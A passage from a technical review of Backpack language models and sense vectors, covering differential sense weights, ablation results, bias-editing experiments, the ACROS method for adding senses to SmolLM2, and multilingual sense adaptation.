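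The original Backpack could not produce the vector (2, −1) from these two senses. Allowing negative weights still does not produce it exactly, because no weight can exceed 1, but weights of 1 and −0.2 give (1.6, −0.8), which points in the same direction and is 80% as long. Training can make up the missing length by learning longer sense vectors.

The same trick solves the artificial task on which the original Backpack failed with few senses. The target in that task was 1.5 times one token's direction minus 0.5 times another's. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1/3 and each token has one sense vector, 1.5 times as long as its direction. When a token appears alone, the target is its direction, and a weight of 2/3 produces it. With two tokens, weights of 1 and −1/3 produce the coefficients 1.5 and −0.5. Skianis and colleagues prove that 1/3 is the smallest $\lambda$ that works here. In their trained one-sense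 model, $\lambda$ ended at about 0.81 and the error was zero to three decimal places.

### Why ordinary Transformers gain less

A Transformer can subtract without negative attention weights. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) traced an example in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", early parts of the model predict "love" again. A later attention head puts a positive weight on the earlier "love", then multiplies that token's vector by matrices whose output lowers the score for "love". For about 85% of the vocabulary, a token's own score is among the ten that this head would lower most when attending to that token.

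*More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (2024) points out that the matrices that make a head copy or delete a token are static, but a Transformer has many heads, and its later layers can process the result further. A Backpack applies the output matrix directly to the weighted sum of sense vectors. A sense vector can store low scores, as sense 10 of "nurse" does for "he", but with non-negative weights it can't lower a word's score in one text and raise it in another.

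If this explanation is right, subtraction should help at the sense layer and make little difference inside the Transformer. Skianis and colleagues tested this with models of about 70 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Differential attention lowered the perplexity of an ordinary Transformer from 21.09 to 21.00. The differential Backpack had a perplexity of 23.52, compared with 24.60 for the original Backpack.

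A fifth model used differential attention in both places and did worse than the original Backpack, with a perplexity of 24.78. The argument gives a reason to expect no benefit from the extra subtraction, but not this much harm. It was a single run, and Skianis and colleagues offer no explanation. The ordinary Transformer may also have been too small to benefit from differential attention. *Differential Transformer* reports that its design needed only about 65% of the parameters to match ordinary Transformers, but in models with 830 million to 13 billion parameters.

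### Which part of the change matters

The differential Backpack reduces the original Backpack's perplexity gap to the Transformer by 31%, from 3.51 to 2.43. This improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because perplexity varied by only about 0.1 across three runs of each Backpack.

The new design makes three changes at once. It adds a second set of weights, lets the total differ from one, and allows negative values. To separate them, Skianis and colleagues trained versions that kept every weight non-negative:

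| How the model forms its sense weights | Perplexity | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax (original) | 24.60 | – |
| Two sets, added together | 24.30 | 28% |
| One set, multiplied by a learned positive factor | 24.51 | 9% |
| Two sets, with $\lambda$ fixed at zero | 24.55 | 5% |
| Two sets, subtracted (differential) | 23.52 | 100% |

The second set alone provides at most 28% of the improvement, which leaves roughly three quarters for the negative weights. Each of these controls had only one run, but the differences to be explained are larger than the usual variation between runs.

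Not every form of negative weights helps. *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* proposes Cog Attention, which takes a weight's magnitude from a softmax over the absolute match scores and its sign from the match score itself. With this rule, negative weights made up 39% of the sense weights' total magnitude, but perplexity was 24.72, no better than the original's.

Skianis and colleagues also trained a Backpack whose weights could be any real numbers. It can express at least as much as the differential model, since it could use the same weights, but its perplexity was 26.67, clearly worse than the original's. Allowing negative weights therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the form of the rule must also make good weights easier to learn. Skianis and colleagues similarly conclude that constraints help training.

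Their mathematical analysis also fails to predict how the benefit of subtraction changes with the number of senses. It implies that the benefit should shrink as senses are added, because extra senses let the original model imitate subtraction. In shorter training runs, the perplexity improvement instead rose from 3.8% with 4 senses to 5.0% with 16, then fell to 3.4% with 64. They suggest that the model needs enough senses before subtracting them becomes useful.

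With only 4 senses, the average $\lambda$ rose above 1, and for one sense it reached 2.15. When a sense's average $\lambda$ is above 1, its weights add up to less than zero, so on balance the model subtracts it. Forcing $\lambda$ below 1 raised perplexity by 0.32 with 4 senses but made no measurable difference with 16.

### What the linear readout costs

To find out how much prediction suffers because the model only adds up sense vectors, Skianis and colleagues put a small non-linear network after the sum. Together with the other rules, this makes a ladder of designs running from very restricted to unrestricted:

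| Model | Perplexity | Gap to the 14-layer Transformer | Relative error when contributions are added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 14 layers (70M) | 21.09 | – | – |
| Transformer, 8 layers (51M) | 23.38 | 2.29 | – |
| Backpack, all weight on one token per sense number | 31.58 | 10.49 | almost zero |
| Backpack, original | 24.60 | 3.51 | almost zero |
| Backpack, Cog Attention | 24.72 | 3.63 | almost zero |
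| Backpack, differential | 23.52 | 2.43 | almost zero |
| Backpack, any real weights | 26.67 | 5.58 | almost zero |
| Original plus non-linear network | 23.97 | 2.88 | 0.67 |
| Differential plus non-linear network | 23.09 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The non-linear network improves the differential Backpack by 0.43, which is 18% of its gap to the Transformer. But the contributions no longer add up to the model's logits, and the error is about two thirds the size of the logits.

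Skianis and colleagues attribute the remaining 82% to depth. The sense network takes up so many parameters that the Transformer inside the Backpack has only 8 layers, while the ordinary Transformer of the same total size has 14. An ordinary Transformer with 8 layers had a perplexity of 23.38, only 0.14 lower than the differential Backpack's. On this account, storing so many sense vectors hurts perplexity much more than adding them up linearly does.

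The percentages don't divide the gap exactly. The missing layers account for 2.29 and the linear sum for 0.43, which together exceed the whole gap of 2.43 because the Backpack with the non-linear network beats the 8-layer Transformer by 0.29. The extra components must therefore help a little. The 18% also depends on the choice of network, and a larger one might have recovered more. The 8-layer Transformer also has 19 million fewer parameters than the Backpack it narrowly beats. Readable sense vectors require either giving up depth or, as in the model that Hewitt and colleagues trained, adding parameters.

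The benefit of subtraction also shrinks as models grow. Skianis and colleagues trained the larger models on OpenWebText, so their perplexities aren't comparable with those at 70 million parameters, but the relative improvements are:

| Parameters | Original Backpack | Differential Backpack | Improvement | Transformer of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 24.60 | 23.52 | 4.4% | 21.09 |
| 170M | 23.84 | 23.15 | 2.9% | not trained |
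| 350M | 20.48 | 19.96 | 2.5% | 18.02 |

At 350 million parameters, subtraction closes 21% of the gap to the Transformer, down from 31%. The differential Backpack's perplexity is still about 11% higher than the Transformer's, almost the same relative gap as at 70 million. Nobody has yet tested the design with billions of parameters.

### Removing senses one at a time

The contributions remain exact when sense weights are negative. When Skianis and colleagues repeated their removal test on the differential model, the predicted and actual changes again agreed to about one part in a million. With the non-linear network, the median error was 44% and the rank correlation was 0.82, so the contributions still gave a rough order of importance but not reliable sizes.

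This agreement follows from the equations, so the single removals mainly confirm that the code implements them correctly. Another test removed the ten largest contributions to the right token's logit together, to measure how much of a prediction a short list can account for. This test follows *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions. It distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from faithful ones, which identify the inputs the model relied on most.

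A position late in a 512-token text has thousands of contributions, one for each of the 16 senses of every token so far. Deleting the top ten divided the probability of the right token by about 42, while deleting ten at random reduced it by about 1%. Keeping only the top ten reduced the probability to about 30% of its original value, while keeping only ten random contributions reduced it by a factor of more than a thousand.

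A short list therefore accounts for much of a typical prediction, though not all of it. These measures also favour models that use few contributions. The Backpack that puts all its weight on one token per sense number has only sixteen contributions to each prediction. It did best on both measures but had the worst perplexity.

Ranking contributions by how much they raise the right token's logit can also miss useful subtractions. In the "bank" example, giving the second sense a weight of −0.5 widens the lead of "loan" over "river" by 2 points, with 0.5 coming from raising "loan" and 1.5 from lowering "river". A ranking based on the logit of "loan" leaves out the 1.5. McDougall and colleagues similarly warn that in ordinary Transformers, searching only for the components that produce the right answer may overlook the ones that lower scores.

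### "Bank" and "rock" in the trained model

Skianis and colleagues measured the weights that their trained models give to two senses of "bank" when predicting what comes immediately after the word, in one text about a river and one about finance. The finance sense's readout in the differential model includes "subsidiary", "mint" and "Treasury", and the river sense's readout includes "River", "rivers" and "stars".

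| Model and sense of "bank" | Weight in the river text | Weight in the financial text |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, finance sense | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Differential, river sense | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Original, finance sense | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Original, river sense | +0.07 | +0.06 |

In the financial text, the differential model strongly subtracts the river sense, much as in the toy example. The original model can't subtract senses, so it separates the two meanings by raising the weight on the finance sense.

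The river text fits this explanation less well. There, too, the differential model gives the river sense a negative weight, so "bank" makes the word "river" slightly less likely even in this text. The finance sense still has a weight of +0.33. The change between the two texts is in the expected direction, but we can't tell from the signs which meaning the text has. Perhaps other words in the river text already promote river vocabulary, or "river" is simply an unlikely word straight after "bank".

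For "rock", the readouts of the two models differ more clearly:

| Model | First sense | Second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Differential | rock, Rock, Rocks, canyon, Canyon | rock, garage, punk, gig, pop |
| Original | rock, punk, metal, shale | rock, bedrock, punk, Stones |

For the word "rock", the differential Backpack has one sense for the mineral and another for the music, while the original Backpack's two most rock-specific senses each mix the two meanings. This may be because a model with negative weights gains more from separating the meanings, since subtracting a mixed sense would lower the scores of wanted words along with unwanted ones. But this comparison covers only one word in one pair of models, and there is no count of how many ambiguous words separate this way.

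Skianis and colleagues counted how many senses give cosine similarities that correlate above 0.6 with human ratings in WordSim-353. In models with 64 senses, the count rose from 8 in the original to 37 in the differential Backpack. With 16 senses, it rose from 6 to 9. The best single sense hardly improved (with 64 senses, its correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.74), so the main change is that many more senses hold information about how words relate.

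They describe this as specialisation, but 37 senses that all reproduce the same ratings could equally have similar roles. Their evidence against this is an average cosine of only 0.14 between different senses of the same word, which doesn't settle the question because the ratings test compares words within one sense number. If a model made sense 2 by rotating every sense 1 vector in the same way, a word's two senses could be nearly perpendicular and still give identical similarities between words. The two readouts would differ, so comparing the word lists would be a better test of specialisation. The larger count does suggest that subtraction leaves fewer senses uninformative. The learned senses also performed better than those Skianis and colleagues took from the attention heads of an ordinary Transformer.

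### A word list with no fixed sign

In the original Backpack, a sense that scores "loan" above "river" favours "loan" in every text. With a negative weight, the same sense favours "river" instead. In the 16-sense differential model, negative weights make up 45% of the total absolute weight, and between 26% and 61% for individual sense numbers. We therefore can't tell from a readout headed by "River, river, rivers" whether the sense will promote or suppress those words.

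The 45% largely reflects the size of $\lambda$ and doesn't mean that the model subtracts a sense in 45% of contexts. When $\lambda$ is at its average value of 0.85, the positive weights add up to at most 1 and the negative weights to at most 0.85, so the negative share can't exceed 46%. Even a fair amount of overlap between the two sets would reduce that share only slightly. $\lambda$ grew from 0.5 to 0.85 throughout the main training run, so the model came to depend more on subtraction as it improved.

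Once we know a sense's weight, we can still calculate its contribution exactly. Without the weight, the readout shows a contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring words, and the context determines which end the sense promotes. Someone reading the sense vectors should therefore look at both ends of the list. When the weight is negative, the sense promotes the lowest-scoring words, which the usual top five or ten doesn't show.

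For a few senses, the top of the list is also misleading on average. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the weights for that sense number always have a negative sum, so its readout is reversed more often than not. A reader could correct for this by checking $\lambda$, a stored number that doesn't depend on the text.

The differential Backpack also spreads its weights more widely than the original. Only 49% of its weights are smaller than 0.001, compared with 66% in the original, so there are more contributions to inspect for each prediction. This contradicts the idea that subtraction works by concentrating the model on a few relevant tokens. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) found the same pattern in an ordinary Transformer with differential attention, whose attention weights were mostly less sparse than those of a standard Transformer.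 They attribute the success of differential attention partly to negative weights, which let it express more.

Negative weights also weaken one of the protections against the arbitrary-basis problem, in which a powerful Transformer uses the sense vectors only as components to combine, so their individual readouts mean little. The differential Backpack can form combinations other than averages of the available vectors, though the limits on its weights still prevent arbitrary ones. The readable senses of "rock" suggest that the trained model does not fully use this freedom.

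### Whether subtraction separates word meanings

The "bank" example suggests that the model uses negative weights to cancel the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. Skianis and colleagues tested this by removing subtraction from a trained model. They either dropped the second set of weights or set all negative weights to zero, then rescaled what was left so that the totals stayed the same.

Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350 at 70 million parameters, from 23.2 to 252 at 170 million, and from 20.0 to 376 at 350 million. The trained models depend on subtraction, but a Backpack trained without it is only about one point worse. The increases therefore reflect how the sense vectors and weights developed together during training, and are much larger than subtraction's contribution to prediction.

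Removing subtraction increased the loss on the next token less after ambiguous words than after words with one meaning, which suggests that the main purpose of subtraction is not to cancel wrong meanings. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 2.45 nats (natural-log units) after words with one meaning in WordNet and by 2.24 nats after words with eight or more. It rose most, by 3.0 to 3.3 nats, after word fragments, punctuation and words missing from WordNet. The larger models showed the same pattern.

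The test considers only the word immediately before a prediction, so it would miss cases in which an ambiguous word affects a prediction several tokens later. It is still strong evidence against disambiguation as the main use of subtraction. Skianis and colleagues conclude that subtraction is a general part of how the model combines senses, and that "bank" is one instance of it rather than the usual case.

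Skianis and colleagues also used *WiC* (2018), short for "word in context", a standard test of word meaning. Each item has two sentences containing the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The sentences come from usage examples in WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the word's two occurrences, separately for the sense weights, the weighted sums of senses and the Transformer's hidden states. They set a threshold on training examples and tested it on 638 new pairs.

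Every method scored between 53% and 58%, where guessing would score 50%. The differential and original Backpacks did not differ reliably, and the one that scored higher at 70 million parameters scored lower at 170 million. Even the hidden states reached only 56% to 58%, so the test may be too hard for models of this size to reveal a difference. The negative weights alone scored 54.2% and 55.3% in the two models, slightly above chance, which suggests that they contain some information about meaning.

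*WiC* is also an imperfect measure of whether a model can tell meanings apart, because it doesn't specify how fine a distinction to draw. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested six instruction-following models, most with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on a new set of sentence pairs built similarly to WiC's. The models averaged 67.7% accuracy, or 71.9% when the prompt listed the word's possible meanings. Many apparent errors occurred because the models drew finer distinctions than the annotators did, such as treating a social club and a decision-making body as different meanings of "club".

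With broader categories of meaning, the same models averaged 74.9% without the list and 81.0% with it. A set with such broad categories would suit small Backpacks better, because the two meanings of "bank" are far apart. The *WiC* result does not support the claim that negative weights help separate meanings, but it is not much evidence against it either.

### Suppressing a gendered sense

Negative weights also let an edit reverse the weight of a profession noun's sense, whereas the 2023 gender edit could only reduce or remove it. For each of 20 profession nouns, Skianis and colleagues used the readout to find the sense with the largest gap between its scores for "he" and "she". They then halved that sense's weights, set them to zero, or made every positive weight negative while keeping its size. They call this last edit suppression.

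They measured bias in six sentence templates as the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she", ignoring which was higher. A gap of zero means no preference, and a gap of 1.92 means that one pronoun is typically about 6.8 times as likely as the other. They measured side effects with KL divergence, leaving out gendered words so that the intended change didn't count as damage.

| Model | Bias before | Sense removed: bias | KL divergence | Sense suppressed: bias | KL divergence |
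|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 70M | 1.14 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.86 | 0.030 |
| Differential, 70M | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.024 | 1.47 | 0.095 |
| Original, 170M | 1.74 | 1.20 | 0.052 | 1.19 | 0.173 |
| Differential, 170M | 1.92 | 1.38 | 0.015 | 1.16 | 0.056 |
| Original, 350M | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.037 | 0.93 | 0.233 |
| Differential, 350M | 1.49 | 1.16 | 0.011 | 1.01 | 0.042 |

At 170 million parameters, suppression reduces bias by 39.7% in the differential model and 31.4% in the original, and it does less than a third as much damage to the differential model. In the two larger original models, suppression reduces bias only slightly more than removal does but has much greater side effects, probably because those models were not trained with negative weights.

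At 70 million parameters, the result reverses. Suppression cuts the original model's bias by about a quarter but the differential model's by only a sixth, and it does three times as much damage to the differential model. Skianis and colleagues can't explain the reversal. They trained one model of each kind at each size for this comparison, so the pattern may not hold in other runs.

The percentages also favour the differential model because it starts out more biased at every size. At 170 million parameters, suppressing the sense in the differential model leaves a bias of 1.16 with a KL divergence of 0.056, while removing it from the original Backpack leaves 1.20 with 0.052. At 350 million, removal from the original gives both a lower final bias (0.96 against 1.01) and slightly smaller side effects (a KL divergence of 0.037 against 0.042). At the two larger sizes, the differential model gives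 a larger reduction in bias for a given level of side effects, but removing the sense from the original leaves about as little bias at 170 million parameters and slightly less at 350 million.

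## Adding sense vectors to an already trained model

The Backpacks in the previous sections all learned their sense vectors from scratch, and none had more than 350 million parameters. Most capable language models are ordinary Transformers, so it would be useful to add sense vectors to one that is already trained. Cruz and Aji tried this in two ways. Replacing the final hidden state with a sum of sense vectors ruined the model's predictions. Adding a small sum of sense vectors to the hidden state left the predictions intact, but the readouts then account for only a small part of those predictions.

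### Converting a Transformer into a Backpack

Cruz and Aji started from SmolLM2-360M, an English-only model with about 360 million parameters and hidden states of 960 numbers. They added a network that computes sense vectors for each token and a layer that computes sense weights from the hidden states. The output matrix then received only the weighted sum of the sense vectors.

They trained one version on ordinary next-token prediction and another by distillation, which also teaches the model to imitate the original SmolLM2's predictions. A third version used distillation with the original Transformer and output matrix frozen, so only the new parts could change. The table gives perplexity on English sentences from FLORES, a translation benchmark, and the share of missing words the model filled in correctly in LAMA, a test of factual recall.

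| Model | Perplexity | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2 | 25.1 | 31.55% |
| Converted, next-token training | 356.9 | 6.95% |
| Converted, distillation | 196.3 | 4.20% |
| Converted, distillation with frozen Transformer | 236.9 | 12.45% |
| The same with 8 senses instead of 32 | 826.0 | 5.20% |

Cruz and Aji rely most on the result from the frozen version. If conversion failed only because further training damaged the original weights, freezing them should have prevented the failure. It did not, so they conclude that the output design is at fault.

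But freezing has its own disadvantage. SmolLM2 learned hidden states that work as inputs to the output matrix, whereas a Backpack uses its hidden states only to compute weights. Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack from scratch, so its whole Transformer could adapt to computing weights, while in the frozen version only the new weighting layer could. Training time may also matter. The frozen version used about 127 GPU-hours, roughly what Cruz and Aji's other method needed to train on 10.5 billion tokens, which is a fifth of the number of tokens Hewitt and colleagues used.

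### Whether 32 senses are too few

Cruz and Aji explain the failure by counting directions. They collected 10,000 of SmolLM2's final hidden states, subtracted the average, and found the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most. The top 8 directions hold 71.2% of the variance, the top 32 hold 84.9% and the top 64 hold 88.3%. It takes 287 directions to reach 95% and 697 to reach 99%. They write the converted model's final vector at position $q$ as an average of $K$ vectors,

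$$h_q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{q,k}\, v_{q,k}, \qquad \alpha_{q,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_{q,k} = 1$$

and argue that with $K = 32$ such an average cannot cover the space that SmolLM2 uses for prediction.

This formula is narrower than a Backpack, which uses the senses of every token so far. Thirty different tokens with 32 senses each give 960 vectors, which could be enough to span SmolLM2's space. The convex-hull limit that Skianis and colleagues describe restricts the output, but not to $K$ dimensions. Even a Backpack with one sense per token can produce outputs in every dimension if the text has enough different tokens.

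The variance calculation also measures how well one fixed set of 32 directions fits all 10,000 hidden states, but a Backpack can use different vectors at every position. Variance doesn't measure importance for prediction either, since a direction along which the states vary little can still determine which of two words the model predicts.

Cruz and Aji themselves call the calculation a "geometric warning", not a proof. The much worse result with 8 senses fits their account, but it is weak support, because fewer senses also mean fewer sets of weights and fewer parameters. Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack needed only 16 senses to match its paired Transformer's perplexity, but it could learn outputs that suited its design, whereas a converted model has to reproduce predictions that a different design produced. Conversion may well be hard for this reason, but the count of 32 doesn't explain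 why. (Lost depth, which accounts for most of the cost of Backpacks trained from scratch, can't be the cause here, because the converted model keeps all its layers.)

### Adding senses beside the hidden state

Cruz and Aji's alternative is ACROS, short for Architecture-agnostic Residual Induction of Sense Representations. It keeps SmolLM2's final hidden state $h_i$ and adds a weighted sum of sense vectors to it:

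$$m_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad z = W\,(h_i + g\, m_i)$$

The sense vectors $C(x_j)_\ell$ and weights $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ work as in the original Backpack, and $W$ is the frozen output matrix. The gate $g$ is a single learned number that scales the addition equally at every position and for every sense. Cruz and Aji froze all of SmolLM2's parameters and trained 131 million new ones, nearly all of them in the network that computes the sense vectors.

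The gate starts at zero, so before training, ACROS makes exactly the same predictions as SmolLM2. The sense vectors can't affect those predictions, so they receive no training signal from prediction errors until the gate moves away from zero.

The training loss has three terms:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{next}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{div}}$$

$L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token loss. $L_{\text{teacher}}$ is the KL divergence between the predictions of SmolLM2 and ACROS, with both models' logits divided by a temperature $\tau = 2$ to flatten the probabilities. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller training signal that results. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average squared cosine between different sense vectors of the same token, so minimizing it discourages the vectors from all pointing the same way. Cruz and Aji set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$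 to 0.005.

The teacher term is zero when the added path does nothing, so the loss favours a small addition unless a larger one improves prediction. After training, ACROS had a perplexity of 25.09 and recalled 31.75% of the facts, almost the same as the original model. These scores show that the addition does no harm, but not that it is useful, because a gate left at zero would also have preserved the original scores.

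The gate ended at −0.0509. Cruz and Aji also report a "contribution ratio" of 1.745% without defining it. It presumably compares the length of the added vector with that of the hidden state. With the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the gate ended even closer to zero, at −0.018, and the sense vectors agreed less well with human ratings of related words. Cruz and Aji suggest that a stronger model leaves less for the added path to improve. Increasing $\lambda$ tenfold made the senses more distinct but did not restore their agreement with the ratings.

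### What the exact readout now covers

Because the output matrix is linear, the logits split into two parts:

$$z = W h_i + g \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, W C(x_j)_\ell$$

The first part is the output of an ordinary Transformer, which the sense vectors don't explain. The second part is a sum of readouts, each multiplied by a known weight and the gate. This sum is as exact as in a Backpack, because the model adds the senses after SmolLM2's final normalisation and no non-linear step follows.

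The sign of the gate also changes how to read a sense. In the toy vocabulary, suppose that the frozen model's hidden state is (1, 0.5), the first sense of "bank" has a weight of 0.8, and the gate is −0.05. The sense's readout is then multiplied by −0.04:

| Token | Logit from the frozen model | Readout of the sense | Amount added | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1 | −1 | +0.04 | 1.04 |
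| loan | 2 | 3 | −0.12 | 1.88 |
| the | 1.5 | 1 | −0.04 | 1.46 |

"Loan" is at the top of the readout, but the sense makes "loan" less likely. A negative weight in a differential Backpack has the same effect, although the sign of that weight depends on the text. In ACROS the weights are never negative and the gate is fixed, so a reader can reverse every list once and use the reversed lists for all texts.

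In this example, "loan" still ranks first because of the frozen model, and deleting the sense would restore the original logits. Deleting every sense from ACROS leaves SmolLM2 with all its associations. If SmolLM2 favours "he" after "developer", removing a gendered sense can remove only the added path's contribution to that preference.

The sense vectors are also a limited guide to what SmolLM2 has learned. The network that produces them receives SmolLM2's token embeddings, so it can use the information about words in those embeddings. But the training loss rewards sense vectors for adjusting predictions that SmolLM2 already makes, not for describing how it makes them.

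### The readings of "article"

Cruz and Aji illustrate the senses with five of the 32 for "article":

| Sense | Nearest words | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | article, articles, published | a published written piece |
| 6 | news, newspaper, press | a news article |
| 21 | ruling, prosecute, judiciary | legal language |
| 9 | topic, discussion, interests | a subject of discussion |
| 25 | substance, content, contribution | what something conveys |

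The groups are easy to tell apart, and some come close to dictionary meanings. Cruz and Aji chose the words by their cosine similarity to the sense vector and kept only single-token words, so the groups are not lists of the words each sense promotes.

Their description doesn't make clear whether they compared the sense with output vectors or with other words' sense vectors. If they used output vectors, the lists are readouts corrected for vector length, and the negative gate means sense 14 makes "article" and "published" slightly less likely. If they used sense vectors, the lists show which words have similar senses but not what any of those senses predicts. Multiplying an actual readout by the gate would settle the question.

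### Telling word meanings apart

To test whether the senses capture meaning more generally, Cruz and Aji used a standard collection of 7,253 words in context, each labelled with its meaning in WordNet. For each word in its sentence, they computed 32 activations, one per sense number. They did the same for a short text describing each possible meaning, such as "bank: a financial institution", and chose the meaning whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to the word's.

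ACROS scored 64.95 F1, which here equals the percentage of correct answers because it answered every item. Always choosing the first meaning that WordNet lists, without reading the sentence, scores 65.2. Supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, reach 79.0. ACROS, which had no labelled meanings to learn from, did clearly better than choosing the definition with the highest probability under SmolLM2 (56.24). But the same matching procedure scores 63.75 with SmolLM2's hidden states, so the senses add little.

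The test also concerns activations, which depend on context. A word's stored sense vectors are the same in every sentence, so any difference between its uses has to come from the hidden states, through the sense weights. A version with only 8 senses scored 64.91, so dividing words into more senses made no measurable difference. ACROS versions of two other models, Pythia-410M and OPT-350M, scored 64.99 and 64.46.

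### Steering towards substitutes

Cruz and Aji also tested whether strengthening one sense makes suitable replacements for a word more likely. They used CoInCo, a dataset in which people suggested substitutes for words in context. In "The reporter filed the article before noon", for example, the suggestions for "article" include "story", "piece" and "report". The prompt asks the model for a substitute, and the edit multiplies one sense's contribution from the target word by $b = 1.2$. This changes the final vector by

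$$\Delta h = g\,(b-1)\,\alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

They measured the change in the logarithm of the total probability of the human substitutes, giving more weight to those that more people suggested. An edit succeeded if the change was positive. They compared five ways of choosing the sense across 5,161 cases:

| How they chose the sense | Average change | Success rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
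| Best for the human substitutes | +0.00164 | 100% | 0.00000057 |
| Best for the model's own top answers | +0.00111 | 89.8% | 0.00000071 |
| Largest contribution | +0.000005 | 49.6% | 0.00000082 |
| At random | −0.000008 | 50.6% | 0.00000011 |
| Longest sense vector | −0.000037 | 48.4% | 0.00000025 |

The 100% success rate is almost guaranteed because that method uses the human answers to pick whichever sense raises them most. A random sense succeeds about half the time, so if the 32 senses behaved independently, the chance that none would succeed would be less than one in a billion.

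The 89.8% is better evidence, because that method uses the model's own most likely answers instead of the human ones. It shows that individual senses push related words in the same direction, and that the method can find this direction without the human answers. But the two sets of answers overlap, so an edit that raises the model's answers will often raise the human ones too. Nobody chose a sense by reading its word list, so the test doesn't check whether sense 14 of "article" means a published piece.

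The effects are also very small. An average change of 0.00164 multiplies the substitutes' total probability by about 1.0016, which would raise a total of 10% to roughly 10.016%. For the word "charge", the best sense raised the probability of "expense" by 0.0028 percentage points. Doubling the substitutes' probability would require multiplying the sense by about 85 instead of 1.2, based on a straight-line extrapolation far beyond what Cruz and Aji tested. The side effects are tiny largely because the edits are tiny. KL divergence, which measures the damage, shrinks with the square of a small edit, so halving the edit halves its benefit but cuts the measured damage to a quarter.

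### Adapting senses to another language

*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (Cruz, Adelani and Aji, 2026) uses sense vectors to adapt an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. The method, SENSIA, trains on up to two million pairs of translated sentences per language. One loss averages each sentence's weighted senses into a single vector and makes it more similar to its translation's vector than to those of other sentences in the batch. A second loss does the same with the hidden state at the end of the sentence, and a third trains next-token prediction in the new language. Training shifts gradually from matching translations to prediction, and the sense vectors are frozen for the second half.

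Across ten pairings of a language with a reasoning or reading test, SENSIA scored 3.56 percentage points higher on average than a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same target-language text. It scored about 2.3 points higher than a method that aligns hidden states instead of senses. Its results were mostly close to those of Goldfish, a set of models trained from scratch in each language, although SENSIA used 2.0 to 3.9 times less target-language text.

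All these scores are close to what guessing would give. SENSIA got between 51% and 55% on two-choice tests and between 28% and 31% on a four-choice test. Cruz and colleagues tuned the scoring settings for SENSIA and then applied them to the fine-tuned and hidden-state baselines, which may have put the baselines at a disadvantage. In Chinese, which the English tokenizer breaks into many fragments, SENSIA scored 6.2 and 5.3 points below Goldfish on two tests and 1.3 points above it on the third.

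The sense loss seems to contribute. Without it, accuracy in Indonesian fell from 51.6% to 48.4% on one two-choice test and from 29.1% to 25.2% on the four-choice test. Cruz and colleagues also tested whether the English senses kept their structure by comparing the pattern of similarities among a word's 16 senses with the pattern for its translation. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.30, against 0.16 to 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning. This modest improvement is weak support for their claim that the structure is largely preserved. The test also compares sense vectors only with one another, so it doesn't show which words they promote in the new language.

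When Cruz and Aji applied SENSIA to ACROS, perplexity in the four languages fell to 7.94, and the model matched sentences to their translations 98.8% of the time, up from 0.9%. The improvement in matching is unsurprising because the training loss directly rewards it. On the two-choice tests, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 55.8% and from 49.2% to 54.2%, but on the four-choice test it was 23.1%, slightly below chance. Cruz and Aji did not compare the model with a SmolLM2 fine-tuned on the same text without senses, so the gains could come from the extra training rather than the sense vectors.

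## Reading the weights of ordinary Transformers

ACROS adds readable vectors to a Transformer but does not explain the Transformer's own weights. Those weights also contain many fixed vectors of the same length as a hidden state. One can multiply these vectors by the output matrix too, but other layers act between them and the output.

A Transformer keeps one running vector at each position. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update, and adds it. A vector that layer 5 adds is therefore still part of the sum when the model reaches the output matrix, and the projection measures this direct effect, though only approximately because of the final normalisation. Layers 6 and above also read the running vector, so layer 5's vector can affect what they add. The projection leaves out this indirect effect.

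In the toy vocabulary, suppose a layer adds the vector (1.5, −0.5), and a later layer reads the first entry and adds twice its value to the second. The vector reaches the output matrix as (1.5, 2.5).

| Token | Direct readout | Readout including the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| river | −1 | 5 |
| loan | 3 | 3 |
| the | 1 | 4 |

The direct readout ranks "loan" highest and "river" lowest, but the true effect is the reverse. Real models contain layers that counteract earlier ones. For example, McDougall and colleagues found an attention head that lowers the score of "love".

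### Attention heads as sense vectors

An attention head computes weights over the earlier positions, and it also has two matrices that determine what it copies from them. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector at each position into a shorter one, and a second matrix $W_O$ expands it again. (Papers call $W_O$ the head's output matrix, but it is not the matrix that produces logits.) If the head reads token embeddings directly, head $\ell$ adds

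$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, W_O^\ell W_V^\ell\, E x_j$$

at position $i$. Everything after the weight $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ depends only on the token, so each head gives each token a fixed vector:

$$C(x)_\ell = W_O^\ell W_V^\ell\, E x$$

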